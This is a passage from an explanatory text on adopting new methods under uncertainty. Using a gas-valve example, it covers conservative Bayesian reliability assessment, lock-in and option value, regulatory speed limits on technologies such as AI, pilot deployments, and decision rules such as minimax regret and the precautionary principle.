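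They could remove this limit if they had evidence that the valve may never fail. If they were 90% sure that it never would, the lowest prediction after 1,000 closings would be 0.996, and it would approach 1 as the record grew. But the guarantee for an unlimited future would stay at 90% no matter how many surges the valve survived. In the worst case, the other 10% is the probability that the valve has a failure rate too low for the record to have revealed but high enough to cause a failure eventually.

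Salako and Muhammad show that with only two ranges, a single failure reduces the lowest prediction to zero, however many successes accompany it. The belief that f is at most 0.0001 allows f to be exactly zero, so the worst prior can put all of that range's probability at zero, which a failure rules out. Only the doubtful range remains, and there the worst prior can put all the probability on the valve almost always failing. To avoid this, the engineers must also be able to say how likely the valve is to be very reliable but imperfect.

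Salako and Muhammad compare their method with a uniform prior by assigning three ranges the same probabilities that they have under that prior. With the full uniform prior, 4,602 successes are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will all succeed, but with only the three probabilities, 46,861 are needed, about ten times as many. The difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior distributes probability within each range.

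Under the uniform prior, one failure doubles the required total to 9,229. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 paper in which Littlewood and Wright showed that, after a developer fixes the fault, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the fix made no difference than to start the count again at zero. Starting again would require only 4,602 new successes.

All these predictions depend on the beliefs in the third step. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions engineers who claim to be 90% sure of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 because the developers followed the strictest level of an industrial safety standard. Littlewood and colleagues have seen this kind of reasoning but do not recommend it. Conservative inference protects an adopter from unstated assumptions, but an overly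 optimistic stated belief will still produce an overly optimistic prediction.

### Replacing a method with one thought to be better

An engineer may know little about a new valve except that it improves on the old one. Littlewood and colleagues ask how much the old system's record can then add to the evidence of the new one's reliability.

Suppose the old valve fails in one surge in 1,000 and the engineers are 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new valve fails as often as the old one if they are right and every time if they are wrong. Its average failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009. If they were certain that it was no worse, the maximum would be 0.001.

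Successful trials of the new valve quickly rule out the highest failure rates. If the engineers are 99% sure that the old valve's failure rate is at most 0.001, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, ten successes bring the worst-case average for the new valve's failure rate down to 0.0051, and 1,000 successes bring it down to 0.00104. Further successes barely lower it, because the engineers have never said that either valve's failure rate might be below 0.001. If they also think there is a 50% chance that the old valve is perfect, 10,000 successes bring the average down to 0.000037, or 1 in 27,000.

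Engineers who are certain that the new valve is no worse than the old one may use what they know about the old valve's failure rate as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this prior is optimistic once the trials begin, although it looks cautious because it gives the new valve no credit for being an improvement.

Suppose the old valve is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. If the engineers give the new valve the same prior and it then closes 100 times in a row, they can dismiss the rate of 1 in 10 almost completely and will expect the new valve to fail about once in 9,700 surges. But if the old valve's rate is 1 in 10, the new valve's might be 1 in 100, which is still better. A valve with a failure rate of 1 in 100 has a 37% chance of closing 100 times in a row, so the engineers cannot rule that rate out. If they replace 1 in 10 with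 1 in 100 in the new valve's prior, the expected failure rate after the same record is about 1 in 360.

The mediocre valve fails less often than the terrible one, so it is harder to detect in trials. Copying the old valve's prior is the most pessimistic choice before any trials. But as successes accumulate, engineers who use that prior discard their doubts too quickly, because those doubts are about a valve so bad that it would have failed in the trials.

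The amount of testing a new system needs depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's average failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. An assessor who is 90% sure that the new system is no worse needs 100,000 failure-free runs to bring the new system's worst-case average failure rate down to 1 in 8,800. The standard test formula requires only 40,394 runs to claim that rate with 99% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, the same 100,000 runs support a rate of 1 in 38,000, for which the formula would require 175,000.

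Such confidence can come from better development methods, the removal of known defects or the addition of an independent protective device, according to Salako and colleagues. None of these gives certainty, because a repair can introduce a new fault. The conditions of use may also change while the method stays the same. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4. Its designers wrongly believed that the new rocket would place no greater demands on the unit.

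*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows that more successes by the old system can reduce the guaranteed confidence in the new one, even when the belief that the new one is an improvement is correct. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the old valve is excellent, and a 90% chance overall that the new one is no worse. The 10% doubt might apply only to cases in which the old valve is excellent. If a long record then shows that the old valve is excellent, the chance that the new one is no worse falls to 50%.

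This cannot happen if the engineers are 90% sure that the new valve is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's failure rate turns out to be. They could reasonably believe this if the new system is the old valve with a second, independent valve added. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement and show that the old system's successes then steadily raise confidence in the new one. But without trials of the new system, even an endless record from the old one cannot guarantee more than 90% confidence.

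The gain from an old record can be modest. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an automated vehicle that moves to an area with fewer difficult situations. With 200 successful runs in the new area alone, the guaranteed confidence that the failure rate meets its target is 0.844. Adding 1,000 successful runs from the old area raises it to about 0.899, and further runs there add very little.

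### When trial outcomes are correlated

The calculations so far assume that the trials are independent. If a test bench repeats nearly the same surge each time, they are not, and thousands of successes may provide little more evidence than one.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the probability of failure can depend on the previous outcome. At the extreme, every outcome is the same as the first. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then has a 0.9999 chance of passing every trial, whether there are ten or ten million.

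Correlation between trials can matter even if the assessor thinks it unlikely. In Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor gives a 5% probability to successes and failures coming in clusters and another 5% to their tending to alternate. The guaranteed confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 at first rises with each success, almost as it would for independent trials, but then peaks and falls toward zero as successes accumulate. The possibility of clusters causes the decline, and the possibility of alternation makes no noticeable difference.

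Suppose the plant's engineers are 95% sure that their trials are independent and that the valve fails in 1 surge in 10,000. They assign the other 5% to the possibility that the bench always repeats one kind of surge, which the valve survives, and that the valve would fail in 1% of real surges. After 10,000 closings without a failure, the probability of the first explanation falls to 87%, and after 30,000 it falls to 49%. A valve with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 should fail about three times in 30,000 independent trials, so a run with no failures makes it more likely that the bench is too easy.

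The valve's perfect record could also mean that it never fails. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that doubts about independence matter much less if the assessor gives this possibility some probability from the start. The engineers could also investigate the bench directly, by varying the pressure and temperature between trials or by fitting a faulty valve to check that the instruments detect when it stays open.

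Poor records can also lead to overconfidence. The plant might log that a valve failed without noting whether it stayed open during a surge or closed when there was no surge. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies this kind of gap in the records of automated vehicles and finds that an assessor who tries to allow for the missing detail cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

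### Building confidence through limited use

An adopter may be able to show that a method will probably be safe for the next few months, even if they cannot show that it will be safe for its whole life. Each period without a failure then provides evidence that the method will be safe for a longer one. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping. They use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a confidence horizon, the amount of future use for which the chance of an accident stays below an acceptable limit.

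*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the idea to aircraft. A successful type may make 100 million flights or more, while test pilots might make only about 1,000 before it enters service. Those test flights cannot support a claim about the type's whole life, but they may be enough to support one about the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If nothing goes wrong in that period, it helps justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

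How fast an adopter can expand depends mainly on its initial beliefs. Suppose a gas company wants at least a 95% chance of no failure in each stage, and its new valve has closed in all 100 realistic bench tests. If the company starts with a uniform prior, it can allow only five real surges in the first stage. If it instead starts out 90% sure that the valve never fails, and assumes the worst about the other 10%, it can allow about 310. If the valve closes in all of those, the next stage can include almost 1,300 surges.

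Bishop and colleagues point out that a growing fleet uses up its confidence horizon faster. At one surge a month in each pipe, a single pipe would take 26 years to reach 310 surges, while 100 pipes would take about three months. The company therefore has to limit both the number of valves it fits and the time between reviews.

Dividing a fixed number of uses into stages does not reduce the chance that at least one will fail. With a uniform prior and 100 successes so far, the chance of 900 more uses without a failure is 101/1,001, or about 10%. That chance is the same whether the company runs all 900 at once or in about 45 stages, each with a 95% chance of success. Stages do let the company stop after a failure. If it fits a valve that never works to 100 pipes at once, it may have many failures before it can remove them all, but if it starts with one pipe, it will have only one failure before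 it can stop.

The people near that first pipe still face the full risk of a flawed design. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on automated vehicles, objects that this approach exposes other road users to undue risk. The same objection applies to arguments that a system is "probably perfect" and to phased updates. It is strongest for the first stage, when there is little or no record of use and the claim of safety depends almost entirely on the developer's prior beliefs. If those are too optimistic, the first users discover the mistake. The talk proposes building confidence in stages from the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe, instead of from accident-free testing alone.

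Sometimes an adopter can gain experience without putting anyone at greater risk. The gas company could fit the new valve in the same pipe as the old one and record separately whether each closes. The pipe would be unprotected only if both stayed open, so a new valve that never worked would leave the people nearby no worse off than before. Every surge would test the new valve under real conditions. This works only if the new valve does not interfere with the old one, and many methods cannot run side by side. Two drugs, for example, may be dangerous together even if each is safe alone.

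## When adoption cannot be reversed or a failure ends the series

A plant that fits the new valve beside the old one can remove the new valve if it fails. Many adopters lose this option, for example because the manufacturer stops making the old valve, the crew that maintained it retires, or the plant has to weld the new valve into the pipe. An adopter who can no longer return to the established method is locked in, and a long time horizon is then a much weaker reason to adopt a doubtful method.

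### Later uses without a way back

Suppose the plant must weld in the all-or-nothing valve for all N surges. It can expect qN closings from the new valve and sN from the old one, so it should switch only if

q > s.

If the plant cannot refit the old valve, which closes in 90% of surges, it must be 90% sure of the new design whether it expects one surge or a million. The first surge still shows whether the design is sound, but the plant cannot act on the result. The threshold of 8.3% for a hundred surges depended on being able to refit the old valve after one failure. Lock-in likewise keeps the threshold at the single-use figure of 83% for the valve that closes in either 98% or 50% of surges.

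This gives a way to measure the value of reversibility. With a hundred surges ahead and an even chance that the design is sound, a reversible trial gains 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 4.55 closings on average. An irreversible switch would lose 40 on average, so the plant would keep the old valve and gain nothing. Keeping the old valve in storage and a crew who can refit it is therefore worth up to 4.55 closings to the plant.

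Often an adopter expects to be able to go back but is not certain of it. Let r be the probability that going back turns out to be possible. A flawed valve costs s at the first surge and, with probability 1 − r, another s at each of the remaining N − 1. The odds that the design is sound must then exceed

s[1 + (1 − r)(N − 1)]/(N(1 − s)).

With s = 0.9 and a 10% chance of lock-in, the threshold for q at a hundred surges is 0.50 instead of 0.083. It never falls below 0.47, however many surges there are, because each extra surge adds to the possible loss as well as the possible gain.

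### Costly returns and damaging failures

Going back may be possible but expensive, or the failed first use may do damage beyond the failure itself. Let K be this extra cost, measured in successes. A sound design still gains N(1 − s), while a flawed one now costs s + K, so the basic odds formula becomes

q/(1 − q) > (s + K)/(N(1 − s)).

If K is only the cost of refitting the old valve, the plant can leave a flawed valve in place whenever refitting would cost more than the closings it would recover. It would then lose s at every surge, so the total loss from a flawed valve never exceeds Ns, and a switching cost alone can never raise the threshold above s. With s = 0.9 and ten surges, a refit cost equal to five closings raises the threshold from 0.47 to 0.86. A cost equal to twenty closings raises it to 0.90, and a higher cost raises it no further.

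The damage a failure can do has no such limit. Suppose the old valve fails by letting some gas through, but the new valve fails by shattering and rupturing the pipe, which does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary failures.

| Surges expected (N) | Threshold for q without the damage | Threshold for q with K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.0089 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.50 |
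| 100,000 | 0.00009 | 0.091 |

The damage multiplies the required odds by about 1,100, and few plants will have the 10,000 surges needed to lower the threshold to 0.50.

The plant could instead gather evidence without putting the pipe at risk. If its engineers are 90% sure of the design and expect a hundred surges, they need to raise the odds in its favor from 9:1 to 100:1. A bench test with a likelihood ratio of about 11 would be enough.

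In the table, a sound valve never fails. If it instead fails in one surge in 10,000 and shatters when it does, the expected damage is 0.1 of a closing per surge, slightly more than the 0.0999 gained because the new valve closes more often than the old one. The plant should then reject the new valve even if it is certain that the design is sound. When K is large, the adopter therefore needs to know the sound method's failure rate as well as the probability that the method is sound.

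K also has to be damage that the old method does not cause. If every failure ruptured the pipe, whichever valve was installed, the loss from a flawed valve and the gain from a sound one would grow by the same factor, and the threshold would return to its original value. So anyone who cites a possible catastrophe as a reason to keep an established method should check how often that method leads to the same catastrophe.

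### When the first failure ends everything

Suppose now that any failure destroys the plant, and that the operators want only to complete N closings without one. The old valve does this with probability sᴺ. For a new method whose reliability has a uniform prior, the probability is 1/(N + 1), as in the earlier table of failure-free runs.

| Uses (N) | Known method, s = 0.9 | New method, uniform prior |
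|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.1% |
| 33 | 3.09% | 2.94% |
| 34 | 2.78% | 2.86% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.99% |

The established method is ahead for up to 33 uses, but the new method overtakes it at 34, even though the new method's expected success rate is only 50% and nobody can go back after adopting it.

The new method benefits from the spread of its possible success rates, not from learning. The operators choose a method at the start, and no outcome could lead them to change it, since a success is a reason to continue and a failure leaves nothing to decide. If 1,000 plants have the old valve and 1,000 have new valves whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 28 of the first group and 29 of the second will still be standing after 34 surges. The 28 still have a 10% chance of failure at every surge. Nearly all of the 29 have valves with success rates above 0.9,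 because most plants with worse valves have already been destroyed, and their average chance of failure at the next surge is under 3%.

The chance of an unbroken run is the average of pᴺ, which is at least as large as the Nth power of the average p. This is why, in the earlier comparison, the all-or-nothing valve was more likely than the grit-prone one to close ten times in a row. The rule for an all-or-nothing method is q > sᴺ, so ten uses reduce the threshold from 0.90 to 0.35 even when adoption cannot be reversed. The q > s rule under lock-in applies to an adopter who counts successes, not to one for whom a single failure cancels them all.

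In a medical example from Viscusi and Zeckhauser, a patient needs two periods of treatment, may die in either, and is sure to live through a third if he survives both. A treatment with a known success rate of 0.5 gives him 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 expected period of life. If the rate is unknown, with a uniform prior, his chance of surviving the second period after surviving the first is 2/3, so the expected total is 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 1.17. This gain of a sixth of a period is twice the gain in their other example, where the patient could switch treatments after a failure.

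*Bernoulli two-armed bandits with geometric termination* (Berry and Viscusi, 1981) analyzes a bandit problem that stops at the first failure. If the options are independent, a person who has just succeeded with one should use it again, whether the reward comes with each success or only for surviving to the end. Berry and Viscusi also find that prior information about an option makes it less attractive, because it reduces the prospect of long-term survival. For example, a method with a uniform prior on its success rate has a 1 in 11 chance of ten straight successes. If 200 earlier trials with 100 successes had established nearly the same average success rate, the chance would be about 1 in 830.

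In *Maximizing the length of a success run for many-armed bandits*, Berry and Fristedt extend the analysis to many options and to successes of different value. If the options are independent and the weights on later successes meet a condition they call superregularity, the adopter can do as well as possible by choosing the right option at the start and using it throughout.

The answer depends heavily on what the operators value. If every closing before the first failure has value, the old valve yields nine closings on average over an endless series. The uniform-prior method yields an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which passes nine only after about 12,400 uses. An adopter who values each success should therefore keep the established method for much longer series than one who cares only about reaching the end.

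At the crossover of 34 uses, the two methods have a 2.78% and a 2.86% chance of getting through without a failure, so operators who cannot survive a failure gain almost nothing by choosing the better one. They would gain much more by reducing the number of surges, perhaps by running the pipe at lower pressure or shutting the plant early. With the old valve, the chance of no failures is 35% over ten surges and 59% over five. If each successful closing of the valve is worth one unit and the first failure does more than nine units of harm, the plant should not run with the old valve.

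The adopter's aim makes no difference in one special case. Suppose a supplier delivers two valves, one that closes in 98% of surges and one that closes in 50%, but the labels have come off. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem*, prove that the plant should always use whichever valve is currently more likely to be the 98% one. This maximizes the chance of at least k closings in n surges for every k, including an unbroken run. In this case, each surge provides evidence about both valves, whichever one is used. When the choice is between a new method and an established one whose success rate is already known, only using the new method provides useful evidence, so the adopter's aim matters.

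### The value of waiting

An adopter who cannot undo a choice may be able to postpone it. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, studied such delays in the development of natural land, where building is permanent but a decision to preserve can be changed later. Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty and a chance to learn more.

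Suppose the plant expects a hundred surges and is 95% sure that the all-or-nothing valve works, but would have to weld it in permanently. The old valve closes in 90% of surges, so switching now gains 100 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 5 closings on average. But by the time ten surges have passed, a laboratory study will show for certain whether the new design is sound, whatever the plant does.

- If the plant waited and then ignored the study, it would gain 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 closings.
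- If it waits and switches only if the design is sound, it gains 0.95 × 90 × 0.1 = 8.55.

The quasi-option value is the difference, 4.05 closings, and it comes entirely from the expected saving of not welding in a flawed valve. Waiting loses half a closing, so the plant does 3.55 closings better by waiting than by switching now, even though switching now is better than never switching.

In 1994, Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment, where a firm cannot recover the money it has sunk into a factory. A firm would compare investing later with investing now, which gives 3.55 for the plant. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how Dixit and Pindyck's option value relates to the earlier one. In both traditions, a positive expected gain is not enough to justify an irreversible commitment.

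To find how sure the plant would have to be to commit at once, let D be the number of surges before the study ends. Committing early gains 1 − s at each of those D surges if the design is sound and loses s at all N surges if it is flawed. The odds must therefore exceed

Ns/(D(1 − s)).

For the plant, the required odds are 90:1, a probability of 98.9%. With a thousand surges ahead and the same study, the required probability would be 99.9%. N and D were the other way round in the earlier formula for a reversible method whose results arrive late, Ds/(N(1 − s)). A longer horizon therefore lowers the required odds when the adopter can go back, but raises them when the adopter cannot and the information will arrive regardless.

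Waiting has these benefits only if both options remain available. If the old valve is corroding, or the manufacturer will sell the new one only this year, delay also removes an option. A plant that can adopt the new valve only now should use the ordinary rule, q > s.

### Information from time and information from use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning and explain that the possibility of such information strengthens the case for postponing development. The laboratory study is an example of independent learning. But sometimes a method's flaws appear only when someone uses it, and then waiting uses up surges without bringing any information.

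If the only way to learn how reliable a method is is to use it, a small irreversible trial may be the best choice. Suppose a gas company has 100 pipes that will each face ten surges. It can weld the new valve into one pipe, see what happens in the first surge, and then decide about the other 99.

- If the design is flawed, the company loses 0.9 of a closing at each of ten surges in one pipe, or nine in all.
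- If it is sound, the company gains 0.1 at each of ten surges in the first pipe and nine surges in each of the others, or 90.1 in all.

Trying the valve in one pipe is worthwhile if q is above about 0.09. If the company had to weld the valve into every pipe at once, q would have to be above 0.90 for adoption to be worthwhile. Being locked in for one pipe does little harm when the company can still choose for the rest, so having many pipes helps make a trial worthwhile, as having many surges did when the plant could reverse its decision.

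This works only if a failure in a smaller trial does less damage. It offers no protection if a single failure can set fire to the whole network, because a trial on even one pipe then risks the full K. It also cannot replace waiting if the flaw takes years to appear. If corrosion takes five years to weaken a valve's spring, as it may, fitting 100 valves instead of one would not expose the flaw in the first year.

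### A limit on how fast a technology grows

Many technologies reveal their dangers through both use and time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator and a firm, such as an AI company, that is expanding a technology of this kind. Their main assumptions are these:

- The technology is either good or bad for society. At a larger scale, a good one does more good and a bad one more harm.
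- The firm can increase the scale or hold it steady, but can never reduce it.
- Both a larger scale and the passage of time can bring information. The two kinds may depend on each other, as when a side effect becomes visible only after enough time.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, which does not know what else the firm may learn.
- The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it escapes some of the harm or keeps an outsized share of the gains.

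A gas company that bears only half the harm from failures fits the last assumption. If the valve could not be removed once installed, the company would install it when the odds that the design was sound passed 4.5:1, while the people living near its pipes would want it to wait until the odds passed 9:1.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap without paying a tax, and the regulator can adjust later caps as it learns. To set the caps, the regulator works out what scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. For the gas company, the cap might be one pipe in the first year and 100 in the second if the first valve closes. If the regulator also feared corrosion, it could hold the cap at one until enough years had passed.

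Their first theorem compares policies by society's expected outcome in the worst case, across everything the firm might learn and every risk-seeking preference of this kind it might have. By this measure, no policy, including any tax, does better than the speed limit. The firm may know nothing beyond what the regulator knows, in which case no policy can do better than direct control. The speed limit guarantees at least as good an outcome as direct control. If a firm that likes risk more than society does stays below the cap, it must have seen bad news or expect useful news soon. Either would give society an even stronger reason to hold back, so the firm's restraint benefits society too.

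Their second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. When the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never later want to replace with a better one. A policy that paid the firm to move up to the cap would fail this test, because once the firm had begun, the regulator would prefer to drop the payment and let the firm stop early if it had bad news.

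Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to a bad technology that may become good while people work on safeguards, though this is less likely at a larger scale. Slower growth then gives people time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it, and both theorems still hold.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on how well the regulator can see the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them. A cap also cannot speed up a firm that is more cautious than society. Because the theorem is about the worst case, a regulator who knows a lot about the firm might do better on average with another policy.

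### Pilots before commitment

The other 2026 model, from Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, is of a firm choosing whether to deploy an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. Deployment has a sunk cost but brings income immediately. Better technology will be available by the second of two periods, though nobody knows how much better. A firm that deployed early captures only part of the improvement, because it built its system around the older technology. A firm that waited or ran a pilot sees the new technology before deciding whether to deploy.

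The pilot earns no income, but it adds a known amount to the firm's capability (its skill at preparing data, checking outputs, training staff and so on), which makes later deployment more profitable. In the model, the firm has a reason to delay, because information about the technology arrives over time, but also a reason to start small, because it can build capability only by acting.

If the future technology is more uncertain but no better or worse on average, waiting and running a pilot both become more valuable, because the firm can decline to deploy if progress is disappointing. The value of immediate deployment doesn't change. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it adds exceeds the pilot's cost. If that capability is valuable enough, the pilot is also better than immediate deployment.

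Tewari illustrates the model with numbers chosen for convenience, in which the technology starts at a level of 1.

| Expected future level | Share of improvement an early system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | **0.117** | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | **0.358** | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | **0.726** | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | **0.947** | 0.726 | 0.160 |

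At an expected level of 1.8, the firm should deploy now if its system would capture at least about 48% of the improvement, and otherwise run the pilot. The pilot costs 0.12 in these units and would be worth running at any cost up to about 0.22. If the early system captures only 20% of the improvement, raising the expected level to 2.4 turns immediate deployment from a loss into a small profit. But the pilot gains much more from the same progress, so immediate deployment falls further behind it. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox.

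The case for deploying now is stronger if the firm would learn more by running the full system than by running a pilot. Waiting is also less valuable if competitors might take the firm's customers. Tewari advises firms to decide before a pilot begins what result would lead to full deployment and what result would end the pilot, since a pilot without such a rule can become a permanent expense.

Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, describes the results as theoretical and the numbers as illustrative. The model also assumes that a flexible system costs nothing extra, although flexibility usually costs something to build. For a safety method, the largest omission is that the pilot never tests whether the technology works. Tewari notes that a pilot would have additional value if it also revealed this. But such a pilot might hurt someone if the technology failed, as could happen in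 the first surge with a new valve.

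## Choosing without a defensible prior

To use the thresholds in the earlier sections, the gas plant needs an estimate of how likely the new valve is to work, which its engineers may be unable to give. If they have never seen a design like it, an engineer who says 20% may have no way to defend that figure against a colleague who says 70%. Economists use the term "ambiguity" for this uncertainty about which probabilities to use, when nobody can defend a single prior.

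Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A person chooses an urn, names a color and wins a prize if a ball drawn from that urn is that color. According to *What's in the Box?*, a study of how preschoolers handle such choices, Ellsberg found that people overwhelmingly prefer to bet on the first urn.

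People who prefer the first urn whichever color they bet on cannot be using a single probability for the second. If they thought red had less than an even chance in the second urn, black would have more, and they should bet on black there. Instead, they act as if both colors had less than an even chance. Someone who thinks the share of red balls could be anything from 30% to 70%, and judges each bet by its worst case, would choose this way.

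The old valve is like the first urn and the new valve is like the second. The plant could also judge each valve by its worst case, but which valve this favors depends on what the plant counts as worst.

### Two rules that need no prior

Suppose again that the new valve is all-or-nothing and that the plant can refit the old one after a failure. The table shows the expected number of closings over N surges.

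| | Design is sound | Design is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old valve | Ns | Ns |
| Try the new valve | N | (N − 1)s |

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. The worst case is Ns closings with the old valve and (N − 1)s with the new one. The second is lower by s however large N is, so a plant that follows maximin never tries the new valve. With s = 0.9 and a million surges, it would pass up a possible gain of 100,000 closings to avoid a possible loss of 0.9 closings.

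This conclusion depends on allowing q, the probability that the design is sound, to be zero. If the engineers cannot agree on q but can all defend a lower limit of 5%, the worst case is q = 0.05, and trying the valve is better if there are more than 171 surges. Conservative Bayesian inference benefits in the same way from evidence that rules out the worst possibilities.

In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing options by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the choice one would have made with full knowledge. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

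- If the plant keeps the old valve and the new design was sound, it misses N − Ns = N(1 − s) closings. If the design was flawed, it has no regret.
- If the plant tries the new valve and the design is flawed, it loses Ns − (N − 1)s = s closings. If the design is sound, it has no regret.

The plant should therefore try the new valve if s is less than N(1 − s), or

N > s/(1 − s).

For s = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9, so the plant should try the valve if it expects ten or more surges. An adopter with a prior of one half would reach the same answer, because the odds formula requires q/(1 − q) to exceed s/(N(1 − s)), and q/(1 − q) is 1 when q is one half. An adopter who uses minimax regret to avoid choosing a prior therefore acts on quite a generous one. The plant would treat a crank inventor's valve the same as a respected manufacturer's, unless it first had grounds to exclude some values of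 q.

The plant can reduce its largest expected regret further by drawing lots. If it tries the valve with probability t, its expected regret is (1 − t)N(1 − s) if the design is sound and ts if it is flawed. Raising t lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

t = N(1 − s)/(s + N(1 − s)).

The table gives the results for s = 0.9.

| Surges (N) | Largest regret if the plant keeps the old valve | Largest regret if it tries the new one | Best probability of trying | Largest expected regret with that probability |
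|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The best probability of trying is one minus the threshold for q. At a hundred surges, a trial is right for any q above 0.083, so the plant should try the valve with probability 0.917. Picking a value of q at random between 0 and 1 and then following the ordinary rule would give the same probability. Few managers would want to defend this method to an accident inquiry, and at ten surges randomizing reduces the largest regret only from 0.9 of a closing to 0.47.

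Under minimax regret, the plant should be much more cautious when a failure does lasting harm. If a flawed new valve also causes damage equal to K ordinary failures, the regret from trying it is s + K, so the plant should try it only if N(1 − s) is greater than s + K. With K = 1,000 and s = 0.9, the plant should try it only if it expects more than 10,009 surges. If the plant must weld the new valve in permanently, the largest regret is Ns from adopting it and N(1 − s) from keeping the old one, so the plant should keep the old valve if it works more than half the time.

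### The case for caution

A precise Bayesian calculation can still be wrong if its prior is wrong. The statistician James Berger, who favors Bayesian methods, warned that a formally rational analysis can be "terrible in a practical sense if an inappropriate prior distribution is used". The plant's prior is likely to come from the manufacturer, who wants to sell the valve, or from engineers who have never seen one like it fail. Over ten surges, a trial is a good choice at q = 0.5 and a bad one at q = 0.4, and an honest engineer may be unable to distinguish between the two values.

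The size of the possible damage is even harder to estimate. After years with the old valve, the operators know how it fails and have procedures for when it does. The new valve may fail in a way nobody has thought of. The operators then don't know K, and if they cannot defend any upper limit on it, they cannot calculate a threshold. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* describes similar gaps in what is known about drugs. Trials before a drug goes on sale may miss side effects that are rare, take years to appear or affect groups such as children and pregnant women. Regulators also have very little safety information about treatments for rare diseases and about gene and cell therapies.

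The precautionary principle is a response to threats like these. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* distinguishes negative versions of the principle, which hold only that precautions need not wait for certainty, from positive versions, which prescribe how to decide. The Rio wording fits the negative description, so it gives the plant no rule for choosing a valve. A common positive version would have the plant delay the new valve until it can be sure the risks are acceptable.

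Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, is another way to argue for caution without a prior. The adopter decides what result would be good enough, makes a best estimate of the unknown quantity, and works out how wrong that estimate can be before each option falls short.

Suppose the plant's operators expect a hundred surges, need an average of at least 90 closings, and estimate q at 0.5. Trying the new valve yields an average of 89.1 + 10.9q closings, which meets the target if q is at least 0.083. The estimate could therefore be about 0.42 too high and the trial would still be acceptable. The old valve is the safer way to meet the target, though, because it averages 90 closings whatever q is. If the plant needed 92 closings, the old valve would fall short and only the new one could meet the target. An organization that is satisfied with its safety record therefore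 has a reason to keep its present method, while one that needs a better record has to take a risk.

### When the more uncertain option is better

Viscusi and Zeckhauser reach the opposite conclusion for adopters who can learn and switch. They argue that if two options have the same expected risk, the more uncertain one is better, as in their two-period treatment example. They also imagine a drug with a side effect whose risk will become clear only after patients have used it. The table shows what regulators think they may find about that risk.

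| Risk of the side effect | Probability that regulators will find this risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 72.2% |
| 1% | 17.8% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% |

The average risk is about 1%, so while patients wait for the evidence they are no worse off than with a drug whose risk is known to be 1%. Regulators would later withdraw the drug if its risk turned out to be 5% or 10%, and otherwise patients could keep taking it. If users of the withdrawn drug went back to one with a 1% risk, the average risk after the evidence came in would be 0.35%.

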